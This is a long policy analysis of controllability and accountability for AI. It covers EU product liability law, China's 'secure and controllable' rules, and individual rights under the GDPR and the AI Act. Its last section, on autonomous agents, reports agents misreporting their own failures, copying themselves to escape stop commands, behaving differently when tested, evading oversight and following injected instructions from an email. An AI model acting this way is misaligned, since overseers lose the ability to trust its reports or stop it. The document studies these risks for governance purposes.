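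One person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group has only one kind of understanding, so the system is still outside meaningful human control. The same could happen at the bank if the supplier's engineers knew that the software misread self-employed people's incomes, but the head of credit signed for its decisions without knowing about this flaw.

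The OECD and NIST frameworks make this split quite easy because they separate the power to override a system from the duty to answer for it. A company could follow either text by having an engineer who understands the system, a reviewer who can stop it and an executive who answers for it, even if the three never spoke to each other. Tracing would require at least one of them to have both the engineer's understanding and the executive's responsibility. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer because it requires overseers to have competence as well as authority, but it doesn't require them to answer for the outcome.

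Tracing also changes the purpose of accountability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want there always to be people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only someone to blame after one. An executive who is named as responsible but doesn't learn about the system until after an accident could do little to prevent it.

Meaningful human control differs from controllability, however. A stop button doesn't satisfy the tracing condition if the person using it doesn't understand the system. A system can also be under meaningful human control with nobody ready to press the button. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless car that can't cope with cyclists might still qualify if the city gave it a separate lane, because designing the car's surroundings is another way to keep its behaviour in line with human reasons.

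The concept has two weaknesses as a rule for companies. First, it is hard to test, because somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. Engineers can time a stop command, but they have no comparable measurement for responsiveness to reasons. Second, it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and that control makes the commander guilty without preventing harm to the victims.

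### Liability without fault

Even if no one deserves blame for the lift, the law can still choose who bears the cost, and a court can make a company pay. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves accept that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it has to be in law.

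There are two good reasons to hold the manufacturer liable. An injured person needs money for treatment whether or not anyone was careless, and a manufacturer can spread the cost over its customers or insure against it. Liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to build in control. Suppose a maker of delivery robots faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost €20 million in compensation, an expected cost of €200,000 a year. If a better stop function cut the chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to €40,000, so the company would gain by installing it at any price below €160,000 a year. Legislators would not have to specify how the stop function should work, which is an advantage over Article 14 because the company knows its robot much better than Parliament does.

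The EU is about to apply this approach to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps and AI systems and let consumers claim for lost data.

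A directive binds governments, which have to pass national laws to put it into effect. Not all of them are ready. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the 9 December deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

Several of the directive's provisions address the worries about learning machines and crumple zones. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that can still update a product's software can't escape liability merely because the software became defective after sale. The maker of the lift would therefore have a much weaker excuse if the lift injured somebody. A third party's mistake also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a case like the Uber crash came under the directive, the pedestrian's family could claim full compensation from the manufacturer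 if the car was defective, even if the safety driver had looked away. The directive protects injured users less, because a court may reduce their compensation if they were partly at fault, so a driver who trusts the autopilot too much could still become a crumple zone.

The directive also shows that strict liability doesn't do away with control. It defines "manufacturer's control" to include the ability to supply updates. The longer a manufacturer keeps this ability, the longer it may be liable for new defects. This is fair, but it could tempt a company to give up the ability to repair its product remotely, which would make the product harder to control. A court might then find that the product was unsafe from the start because nobody could update it.

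Control requirements can also make a claim easier to win. The court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. Article 14 could plausibly count as such a rule once it applies. A patient injured by an insulin pump that had no safe way to be stopped would then have to prove much less. The law on accountability works better here because another law already specifies the control required.

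The directive is less strict than "liability without fault" suggests. A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect, unless the country has removed this defence. The maker of the drone that crashed through a greenhouse would probably pay nothing, because no test could have revealed the flaw in its chip. If the greenhouse belonged to a commercial grower, the claim would fail anyway, because the directive excludes property used only for business.

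It also doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The lift manufacturer would owe the executive nothing for the missed meeting, and people the bank wrongly refused would usually get nothing from the software's supplier.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

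A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped some of these people. The Commission proposed it in September 2022, alongside the revision of the product rules. According to the European Parliament's publication *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that an AI system had caused the damage, and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. A refused loan applicant could have used such an order to find out how the bank's system had treated her, but only if national law gave her a claim.

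In 2020, the Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which went further than the Commission's proposal. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement". By May, the Parliament's internal market committee also considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. The official notice of withdrawal followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

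*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how the argument returned in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members of the Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. This reverses the idea of replacing control with accountability, since Kokalari wants rules about how companies build and use AI to make further liability unnecessary. But a fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate anyone, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

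Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. That would fill a gap, because the product rules exempt a manufacturer that never put its product on the market or into service. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing.

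### Where compensation runs out

Liability works best for something like a delivery robot that knocks over a cyclist. The cyclist knows what hit him, a court can set damages for a broken arm, and an insurer can estimate how often such accidents happen. The manufacturer then has to take into account the full cost of the accidents its robot causes.

The loan system is a harder case, even if national law allows claims for financial loss. Suppose it wrongly refuses 350 people from one town, and each loses €300 by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. Together they lose €105,000, but few would go to court over €300, and most would never learn that the refusal was a mistake. The bank would pay for almost none of the harm, so liability would give it little reason to improve the system. An analyst with the authority to pause the system would help these applicants more than a right to sue.

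Liability also works less well when the harm is greater than the company can pay for. If the robot maker has assets of only €5 million and no insurance, it can pay at most €5 million for an accident that costs €20 million. Its expected cost is €50,000 a year without the better stop function and €10,000 with it. If the stop function costs €100,000 a year, a company able to pay full compensation would buy it, but this one wouldn't. Its victims would also get only a quarter of what they were owed.

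Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the premium would reflect the whole €20 million. But an insurer must be able to estimate the risk and survive the payout, which is difficult for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The European Union lets governments use special schemes to compensate the victims of insolvent manufacturers, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. These schemes won't make products safer unless riskier companies pay more into them. The directive leaves nuclear accidents to international conventions where these apply, so EU law already treats at least one kind of potentially enormous damage separately.

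Some harm also can't be repaired. Money can support the family of a patient killed by an insulin pump, but it can't compensate the patient. If an AI system killed a very large number of people, even a solvent company and a generous insurer could do little afterwards. For risks like these, legislators have to require working controls before anyone uses the system, and be willing to keep it off the market if nobody can build them.

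But control also has limits. Even an excellent stop function wouldn't have kept the drone from damaging the greenhouse, and rules about stop buttons wouldn't require anyone to pay for a new roof.

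## Who is meant to hold the control?

The bank's loan system could have an excellent pause command and still leave a refused applicant powerless, because only the bank can use it. "Controllable" means that somebody can intervene, but four different parties might want to be that somebody:

- the affected person, such as the applicant, who wants a say in her own case
- the operator, in this case the bank, which runs the system from day to day
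- the developer, which builds the system and may be able to change it remotely
- the state, which may want to decide what the system does or says, or who may supply it

More control for one party can mean less for another. If a government makes a developer block certain answers, for example, the state gains control over a chatbot and its users lose some. Chinese officials have used *kekong* for several of these relationships. In technology procurement, they used it for control over suppliers years before the first AI principles.

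### "Secure and controllable" technology

On 3 September 2014, China's banking regulator issued guidance on using "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*) technology to make banks' systems safer. The same Chinese phrase is the heading of principle V in the 2019 AI principles. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) reports that more detailed procurement rules followed on 26 December and required source code to be filed.

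The US trade office objected to China's banking rules. According to Akin Gump's *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China’s Banking Opinions* (2015), the rules appeared to require Chinese people or companies to own or control the intellectual property in certain products, and suppliers to do research and development in China. By 2019, 75% of the technology that financial institutions used was supposed to be secure and controllable. A server with a working off switch could fail this test if an American company owned its patents.

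The National Security Law of July 2015 extended the idea beyond banks. As Bodeen (2015) reported, the law required core information technology, critical infrastructure and important data to be "secure and controllable" to protect China's sovereignty over its cyberspace, but it didn't explain how to meet this requirement.

Chinese officials had a serious security argument. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. Sacks (2015), in *Regulatory Barriers to Digital Trade in China, and Costs to US Firms*, told a US congressional commission that Beijing was genuinely concerned about its vulnerability. Zuo Xiaodong, who co-wrote a Chinese security standard for cloud computing, told China Daily that the purpose was to protect national security "rather than ousting foreign firms".

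But Sacks identified a second aim, which was to build up Chinese industry. An article by Wang, a Chinese central bank official, supports this. According to USITO's *PBoC Official Advocates for Resuming "Secure & Controllable" Requirements in Financial Sector*, Wang explicitly connected "secure and controllable" with local products and was willing to tolerate lower quality and security defects in them for a while. Wang argued that American products were full of "backdoors", hidden ways in, because of a US wiretapping law. On that view, a flawed Chinese product might still be safer than a well-made one that a foreign government can enter. Sacks reports that some Chinese companies disagreed because they were concerned that local suppliers were worse at securing infrastructure, so buying local would expose Chinese networks to attack. A bank that followed Wang's advice might therefore have more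 control over its supplier but be more vulnerable to hackers.

The government suspended the bank rules in April 2015, but Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules* later cited a Reuters report that the regulator had summoned Cisco, IBM and Microsoft to discuss reviving the rules. Draft rules on security reviews in 2017 also used "secure and controllable" as the test for important network products, according to the law firm Hunton.

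The clearest definition came in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018). It gives the user of an information technology product three rights against the supplier:

- **Data control:** the supplier may not take the user's data without authorisation.
- **Product control:** the supplier may not operate or manipulate the product over the network without authorisation.
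- **Product selection:** the supplier may not exploit the user's dependence, for instance by forcing updates or maliciously cutting off supply.

These are sensible protections, and a European bank might want them too. If the supplier of the loan system could change the scoring model without asking, the reviewers would be overseeing a different system without knowing it. The standard also requires evaluators to use non-discriminatory criteria. However, evaluators check whether the supplier can keep delivering, which would presumably be harder to prove for a foreign company whose government might ban exports.

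The American think tank CSIS was more suspicious. Its 2018 analysis, *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, argued that regulators might favour Chinese companies under vague criteria just because those companies seemed more "controllable". The "T" in "GB/T" marks a standard as recommended, but CSIS found that companies often had to follow such standards because state buyers listed them as requirements or customers wouldn't sign contracts without a certificate.

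### "Independent and controllable" technology

Chinese leaders also use a related phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable", which means more than having a foreign supplier open its source code. Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021) describes leaders at China's industry ministry arguing that foreign networks tend not to be controllable, so China must build its own.

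The phrase has since moved into AI policy. In April 2025, Xi Jinping spoke to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, about both kinds of control. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates the state media summary of his speech. Xi first called for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, in a passage about mastering high-end chips. He later called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to ensure "the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI".

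The autonomy in "autonomously controllable" is China's, although English readers can easily take it to mean that the AI controls itself. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets the phrase as essentially a call for technological independence from foreign suppliers. In the later passage, however, Xi treated controllability as a matter of managing AI's risks. Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation* reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang similarly combined the two themes at the 9th Digital China Summit, calling for self-reliance that could withstand outside pressure and for AI that remained safe and controllable.

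### Control over what AI systems say

China's rules on generative AI give the state a different kind of power, over what AI services may produce. In July 2023, China's internet regulator (the CAC) and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* (Gerundino, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of values, and prevent content that incites the subversion of state power.

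The state can enforce this without its own operator at each company because providers have to pass a security assessment before launch, submit documents to the CAC and register in its algorithm filing system. The regulator therefore learns about a service before the public can use it, and a provider that wants to launch has a strong incentive to filter its training data and block risky answers in advance. According to CAC figures that Gerundino and colleagues cite, 988 generative AI services had completed filing by 30 June 2026, and another 598 applications or functions had completed registration.

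In this arrangement, the developer controls the system and the state largely decides what that control is for. Users can close the chat but can't override the filter. A chatbot that accurately described the 1989 crackdown in Beijing might do exactly what its user asked and still break the rules.

Officials give broader reasons for regulating AI. At a conference in November 2025, Yang Jianwen, deputy director of the CAC, cited biased algorithms, deepfakes and gaps in data security, China Daily reported. The Interim Measures address some of these problems by requiring providers to protect personal information, use lawfully obtained data and label generated content, all of which can help users. The system as a whole is therefore more than censorship, although the rules on political content are plainly there to protect the state.

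The Party's view of how AI affects its own power is less certain. Sheehan and Singer write that one of its fears is that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. In its introduction to *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), a summary of another speech by Xi, CSET concludes that he seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. Both could be true, since a chatbot that a company can filter poses a different problem from a future system that nobody can stop.

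The Interim Measures wouldn't apply to the bank's loan system, which scores applications internally and generates no content for the public.

### Do these meanings carry over into the AI ethics texts?

| Text | Who is meant to gain control | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| Bank technology rules, 2014 | Chinese banks and the state | Technology from foreign suppliers |
| National standard on controllability, 2018 | The product's user | The supplier's access to data and products, and its hold over the customer |
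| AI principles, 2019 | Nobody named | AI systems |
| AI ethical norms, 2021 | "Humans" | AI services and the operation of AI systems |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | The state, through the provider | What public AI services produce |

The shared vocabulary is one reason to suspect a connection. Another is that TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, also writes cybersecurity standards. It had issued close to 300 of them by 2018, and CSIS sorted these into eight groups, including "secure and controllable products and services". People who had spent years writing about control over suppliers might well bring some of that thinking to AI.

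The ethics texts seem concerned with whether people can control a system, not with who owns it. Neither the 2019 principles nor the basic requirements of the 2021 norms mention foreign suppliers or Chinese ownership, and Principle VII of the 2019 text, in DigiChina's translation, calls for cooperation across borders. An American loan system that people could stop at any time would meet the 2021 norms on that point, even if it failed the 2014 bank rules. A Chinese system that nobody could stop would clearly break the norms, though it might pass an ownership test. Concern about dependence on foreign suppliers therefore seems to have stayed mostly in industrial and security policy.

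The state is harder to rule out as a holder of control. MERICS, a German research institute on China, warns in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* that references to human rights in the 2019 principles don't imply support for liberal democracy, and that "societal security" implies stability as the Party defines it. "Human control" in the 2021 norms can be read in a similar way. In CSET's translation, the norms give priority to the public interest and count making policy and regulations as a "management activity", so the humans in control might include officials.

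Read literally, the norms' right to withdraw from AI at any time would let someone refuse to have police cameras recognise her face, but few people would expect that to work. MERICS found that China's emerging data rules restricted companies but left the government almost free to use citizens' data for public security. People have had more success against businesses. In 2019, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over facial recognition at its entrance, and won.

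### What European law gives the affected person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives no powers to people who do not oversee the AI system, but other provisions do. For example, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

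Three exceptions apply, when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards.

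The bank would probably argue that it needs to automate decisions on the 9,500 daily applications that no reviewer reads in order to conclude so many loan contracts. Even if a court agreed, a refused applicant could ask for a human to look at her case. This would give her some control over what the system does to her, though she couldn't pause it or use her request to help anyone else.

The 500 applicants whose cases go to a reviewer may fall outside Article 22, unless the reviewer merely follows the score. Article 86 of the AI Act can still apply to them, because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. An applicant can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety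 or fundamental rights.

Article 86 covers most of the uses in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, but not critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient with an insulin pump can't rely on it. Because the EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, Article 86 may be of little use before then.

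Article 86 also doesn't oblige the bank to change its decision. If the bank tells the applicant that her postcode counted against her, she knows what to complain about, but to get the decision changed she would need Article 22, discrimination law or a manager willing to reconsider.

Like Europe, China gives people such rights. Under Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major influence on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The contrast between European rights and Chinese state control is therefore much weaker in a dispute with a bank than in one with the police.

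### What the provider and the state keep

A critic could still object that European oversight leaves the most important choices with the provider, which trains the model, selects the data and designs the controls. The deployer's duty to assign competent overseers doesn't change this. If the loan system has no way to ignore an applicant's postcode, the bank's reviewers can correct individual scores but can't remove the postcode from the calculation. The bank also can't explain more about the model than it understands.

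The bank has some power because it can refuse to buy the system and can negotiate over updates, but that power depends on having an alternative. China's 2018 standard addresses this dependence directly with its right of product selection, whereas Article 14 is about the relationship between the overseer and the machine.

Public authorities also have a role in the European framework. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* links the principle of human agency and oversight to the work of the AI Office, an EU body whose tasks include preparing a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights. This work gives officials influence over how companies use AI, but that influence falls far short of approving what a chatbot says about politics.

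European governments have kept some freedom for themselves, too. Gerundino and colleagues note that the Act exempts AI used for military and national security purposes. The Act therefore gives more protection to a person refused a loan than to someone an intelligence service has put on a watch list, although human rights law still applies to both.

Western governments also want national control of technology. Jelinek (2024), in *Convergence despite differences*, argues that the EU, the United States and China all seek more control over their digital markets and technologies. The article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an interest in making China's policy look normal, but the point doesn't depend on it. In 2015, Sacks told the US commission that China might copy CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for national security threats. Chinese officials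 also accused Washington of double standards for objecting to their demands for access to encrypted data.

Sacks expected Chinese reviewers to take a much broader view of national security than CFIUS, one that also covered social, moral and ideological grounds. The vocabulary also differs. European politicians who want less dependence on American chips usually speak of "digital sovereignty", which is unlikely to be confused with human oversight. In Chinese, *kekong* can refer to either, so readers have to infer the meaning from context.

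### Testing the academic comparisons

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) finds that the EU's strategy aims for ethical outcomes by protecting fundamental rights, while China's mainly aims to foster innovation and has more recently emphasized "common prosperity", a Party slogan about sharing wealth more evenly.

This fits Article 14's focus on fundamental rights and TC260's emphasis on innovation. But a government's main aim does not reliably predict individual clauses. From these aims alone, a reader would hardly expect China's 2021 norms to let people terminate an AI system at any time, or Article 14 to leave out the affected person.

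In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) worry that similar principles around the world create a false impression of agreement. They trace the differences between China and the EU to Confucian and Enlightenment traditions. In their comparison, they place China's "safe and controllable" beside the EU's "technical robustness and safety".

That pairing is reasonable for the 2019 principles, which treat controllability as a quality of the system, but not for the 2021 norms, which appeared seven weeks before the preprint and made controllability a right of humans. The norms' clause therefore belongs beside "human agency and oversight".

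The different purposes of these documents explain more than culture does. The same committee wrote both texts, and Confucian tradition can't have changed much in the two years between them, so it can't easily explain the change. It also can't easily explain why the banking regulator used the same word for American servers.

Philosophy may have influenced other parts of the Chinese texts. MERICS reports that Zeng Yi, a member of the governance committee, had led work on AI principles based on the Chinese philosophical concept of harmony, and the committee's first principle calls for "human-machine harmony". This is evidence about one influential author's views on harmony, not control. The committee also included executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii, who presumably had commercial interests.

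The academic debate in China is also highly diverse, according to the review *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*. One group of scholars concentrated on privacy, equality and responsibility, much as international guidelines do, while another discussed more futuristic forms of AI.

Institutions explain this better because they determine who can enforce a claim to control. Sandvall, Pomortseva and Kämpe (2026), introducing an interview with Tom Abram about Chinese AI regulation, see possible agreement between the EU and China on technical safety and content labelling. They see deeper differences over state authority, individual rights and technological sovereignty. Engineers from both sides could probably agree on how quickly the loan system should stop, but would find it much harder to agree on whether a court could order a ministry to stop using it.

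## Is control of autonomous agents a different problem?

The bank's loan system gives each applicant a score and a decision, and a reviewer can check both. An AI agent takes actions by itself to reach a goal, often many in a row, and may take some that nobody asked for. Lawmakers wrote most oversight rules with systems like the loan software in mind. Since 2024, European, American and British officials have also begun to write about "control" directly, mainly in response to more autonomous AI.

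### From checking outputs to following an agent

Suppose the bank uses an agent to deal with customers who have missed a loan payment. The agent reads their messages, looks up their accounts, moves payment dates, writes letters and reports some missed payments to a credit agency. It handles 400 customers a day and takes about 30 actions for each, or 12,000 in total. One employee supervises it on an eight-hour shift. If she checked every action, she would have 2.4 seconds for each. If she read only the 400 letters, she would have 72 seconds for each but would see one action in thirty. She could read a polite, accurate letter and not know that the agent had also opened the wrong customer's account.

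*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how oversight has become harder as AI has developed. With conventional systems, overseers mainly had to judge whether a single prediction or risk score was correct. With chatbots, they have to judge long texts that may have no single right answer. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Testing beforehand can't cover everything an agent might do, because agents are designed to work without step-by-step instructions and developers can't list all their possible actions.

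Many agents ask for permission before they act, but people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programming. Bank employees might behave differently, but even a very attentive one can't do much in 2.4 seconds.

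Agents differ from the loan system in that their mistakes may lie in a series of actions that each look acceptable. Speed alone doesn't set them apart, since the loan system already decides 9,500 applications a day without a reviewer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. The business lost money, though someone reviewing a single discount might well have approved it.

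Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An AI supervisor wouldn't satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires oversight by people.

A person may also stop an agent too late to prevent harm. Suppose a fault makes the bank's agent report 25 customers an hour to the credit agency for not paying, when they have paid. The first complaint arrives after two hours, and the employee stops the agent within a second, but it has already sent 50 false reports. The bank can withdraw them, but it can't undo another lender's decision to refuse someone a mortgage in the meantime.

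ISO/IEC's definition of controllability still fits agents, but both of its conditions are harder to meet. The controller must be able to see the system's state, but Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. The system must also carry out instructions. If an agent has started other agents or copied itself, a stop command to one of them may leave the rest running.

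Testing a stop command is less conclusive, too, because an agent that recognised the test might obey during it and behave differently afterwards.

### Do existing duties already cover agents?

There is a good case that agents don't need a new legal concept. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, so providers of agents already have to do more than providers of simpler systems. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that anticipatory oversight, in which people deal with an agent's likely actions in advance, is compatible with the article. If reacting to an agent's actions isn't effective enough by itself, the article would already require providers to design for anticipation too.

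For example, the bank could decide beforehand that the agent may move a payment date by up to 30 days but may not report anyone without approval. The employee would then have 200 reports a day to check, with 144 seconds for each. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats human approval or rejection of proposed actions as the kind of oversight the Act envisions, but says that sending every action to a reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose".

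This approach depends on choosing the right actions for approval. An agent that reads a customer's medical letter and then sends an email to an outside address may have leaked private information, even if each action may be harmless on its own. A rule applied to each action separately could miss this.

General safety provisions can also apply to agents. The OECD's override clause, NIST's recommendation on deactivating AI systems, and recital 73 of the AI Act, which concerns constraints that a system can't override, aren't limited to software that produces scores. A lawmaker could reasonably conclude that companies need better methods for meeting these duties rather than additional duties.

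Those methods are still immature. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring case-by-case decisions about how people should oversee an agent, and finds that no existing infrastructure for enforcing rules on running agents can make them. Infrastructure that can might be developed before the duties apply in December 2027.

The larger problem is that many agents fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. The bank's agent doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, so it may not be high-risk, even though it can damage a customer's credit record. The vending machine almost certainly wouldn't be high-risk.

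Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act tacitly relies on systems having clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once they are in use. An agent's boundaries and risks can change much more. If the bank connected its agent to the payment system six months after buying it, the provider would have designed the oversight measures for an agent that couldn't move money. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises the question of who should carry out anticipatory oversight, which Article 14 doesn't settle. The provider knows the agent better, but the bank knows what it wants the agent to do.

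Existing duties are therefore defined broadly enough to include agents, but they do not apply to every agent that could cause serious harm.

### How Western texts now describe control

The AI Act already mentions control in its preamble, which isn't binding. *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, is about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into their own products. The legislators wrote that international approaches had identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue something other than what people wanted. The same sentence lists other concerns, including chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, disinformation and models that copy themselves.

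The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more precise. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission, July 2025), which covers the most advanced models, defines loss of control as a risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". These three abilities roughly match the OECD's overriding, repairing and decommissioning, but "reliably" makes the standard stricter.

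The Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign it must consider loss of control as one of four specified risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, they assess these risks and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and assess again.

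The Code lists several possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to evade human oversight and the level of that oversight. This reverses the arrangement in Article 14, where the stop button is one part of human oversight, because the Code treats oversight as one of the things that affect whether people keep control. The Code also recognises that some risks develop too fast for safeguards or are hard to reverse, as with the bank's 50 false reports. Its definition of "insider threats" includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, because a model might copy itself out of secure storage.

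The chairs who led the drafting assumed, however, that this part of the Code would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Those providers should consider how others are likely to use their models, but the chapter doesn't apply to the systems others build with them. The developer of the model inside the bank's agent might therefore have to assess the risk of losing control of the model, while the bank would have no duties under the Code.

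In October 2026, three American agencies approached control differently, by defining what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance to help developers of advanced AI prepare for and respond to cases in which their systems don't act as intended or authorised. The NSA is an American intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for protecting infrastructure from cyber-attacks. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but it may also apply to companies that use such agents. In this guidance, the US government's new term "super intelligence" (SI) does refer to advanced systems.

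An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they either define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The bank's agent shows how the definition works:

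| What the agent does | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|
| Opens staff files that the bank has told it not to use, because it wants a phone number | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Tries to open the files, but the bank's security software blocks it | Probably a "near-miss", if a real incident was reasonably foreseeable |
| Sends out private data because an attacker hid an instruction in an email | Not in itself, because an attacker directed it, but it may be a cybersecurity incident |
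| Miscalculates a payment while staying within its task and limits | No, this is an ordinary error |
| Reports customers after one day's delay, as the bank instructed | No, even if the instruction is unfair |

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target. One event can be both, for instance if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. Control incidents can also happen outside computing, such as when an agent moves machinery in an unauthorised way.

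The last row of the table shows that the definition protects the operator's control, because it depends on limits the operator sets. An agent that follows the bank's instructions can therefore seriously harm a customer without causing a control incident. Ordinary oversight and discrimination law would still matter to that customer.

The American definition also covers a different problem from the European one. If the agent opens the forbidden files, it may have caused a control incident under the American definition, even if the employee can shut it down a second later. The bank hasn't lost control in the European Code's sense. The Chinese research centre CISS made nearly the same distinction between a machine that misbehaves and one that people can't operate.

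Anthropic's October 2026 report on its own models, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes the kind of event that prompts such texts.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a much broader statement on 30 November 2026, when he told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

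Burnham called for urgent international agreement on four safeguards. One is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. His statement has no legal force, but its central principle covers AI systems in general, whereas the European Code and the American guidance do not.

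### Is this convergence with China?

The language is converging. Burnham's principle is very close to the demand in China's 2021 norms that AI should always be under human control, and TC260 expressed a similar concern about self-improving AI two months before he did. It is more likely that both sides were reacting to the same technology than that the West simply borrowed the idea of loss of control from China. EU legislators wrote recital 110 before TC260 had a principle on the subject, and the Code came out two months before TC260 added one in Framework 2.0.

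China's interest also seems to go beyond diplomacy. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later. But Sheehan and Singer don't think the framework lays the groundwork for a specific international agreement, and they find that China still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

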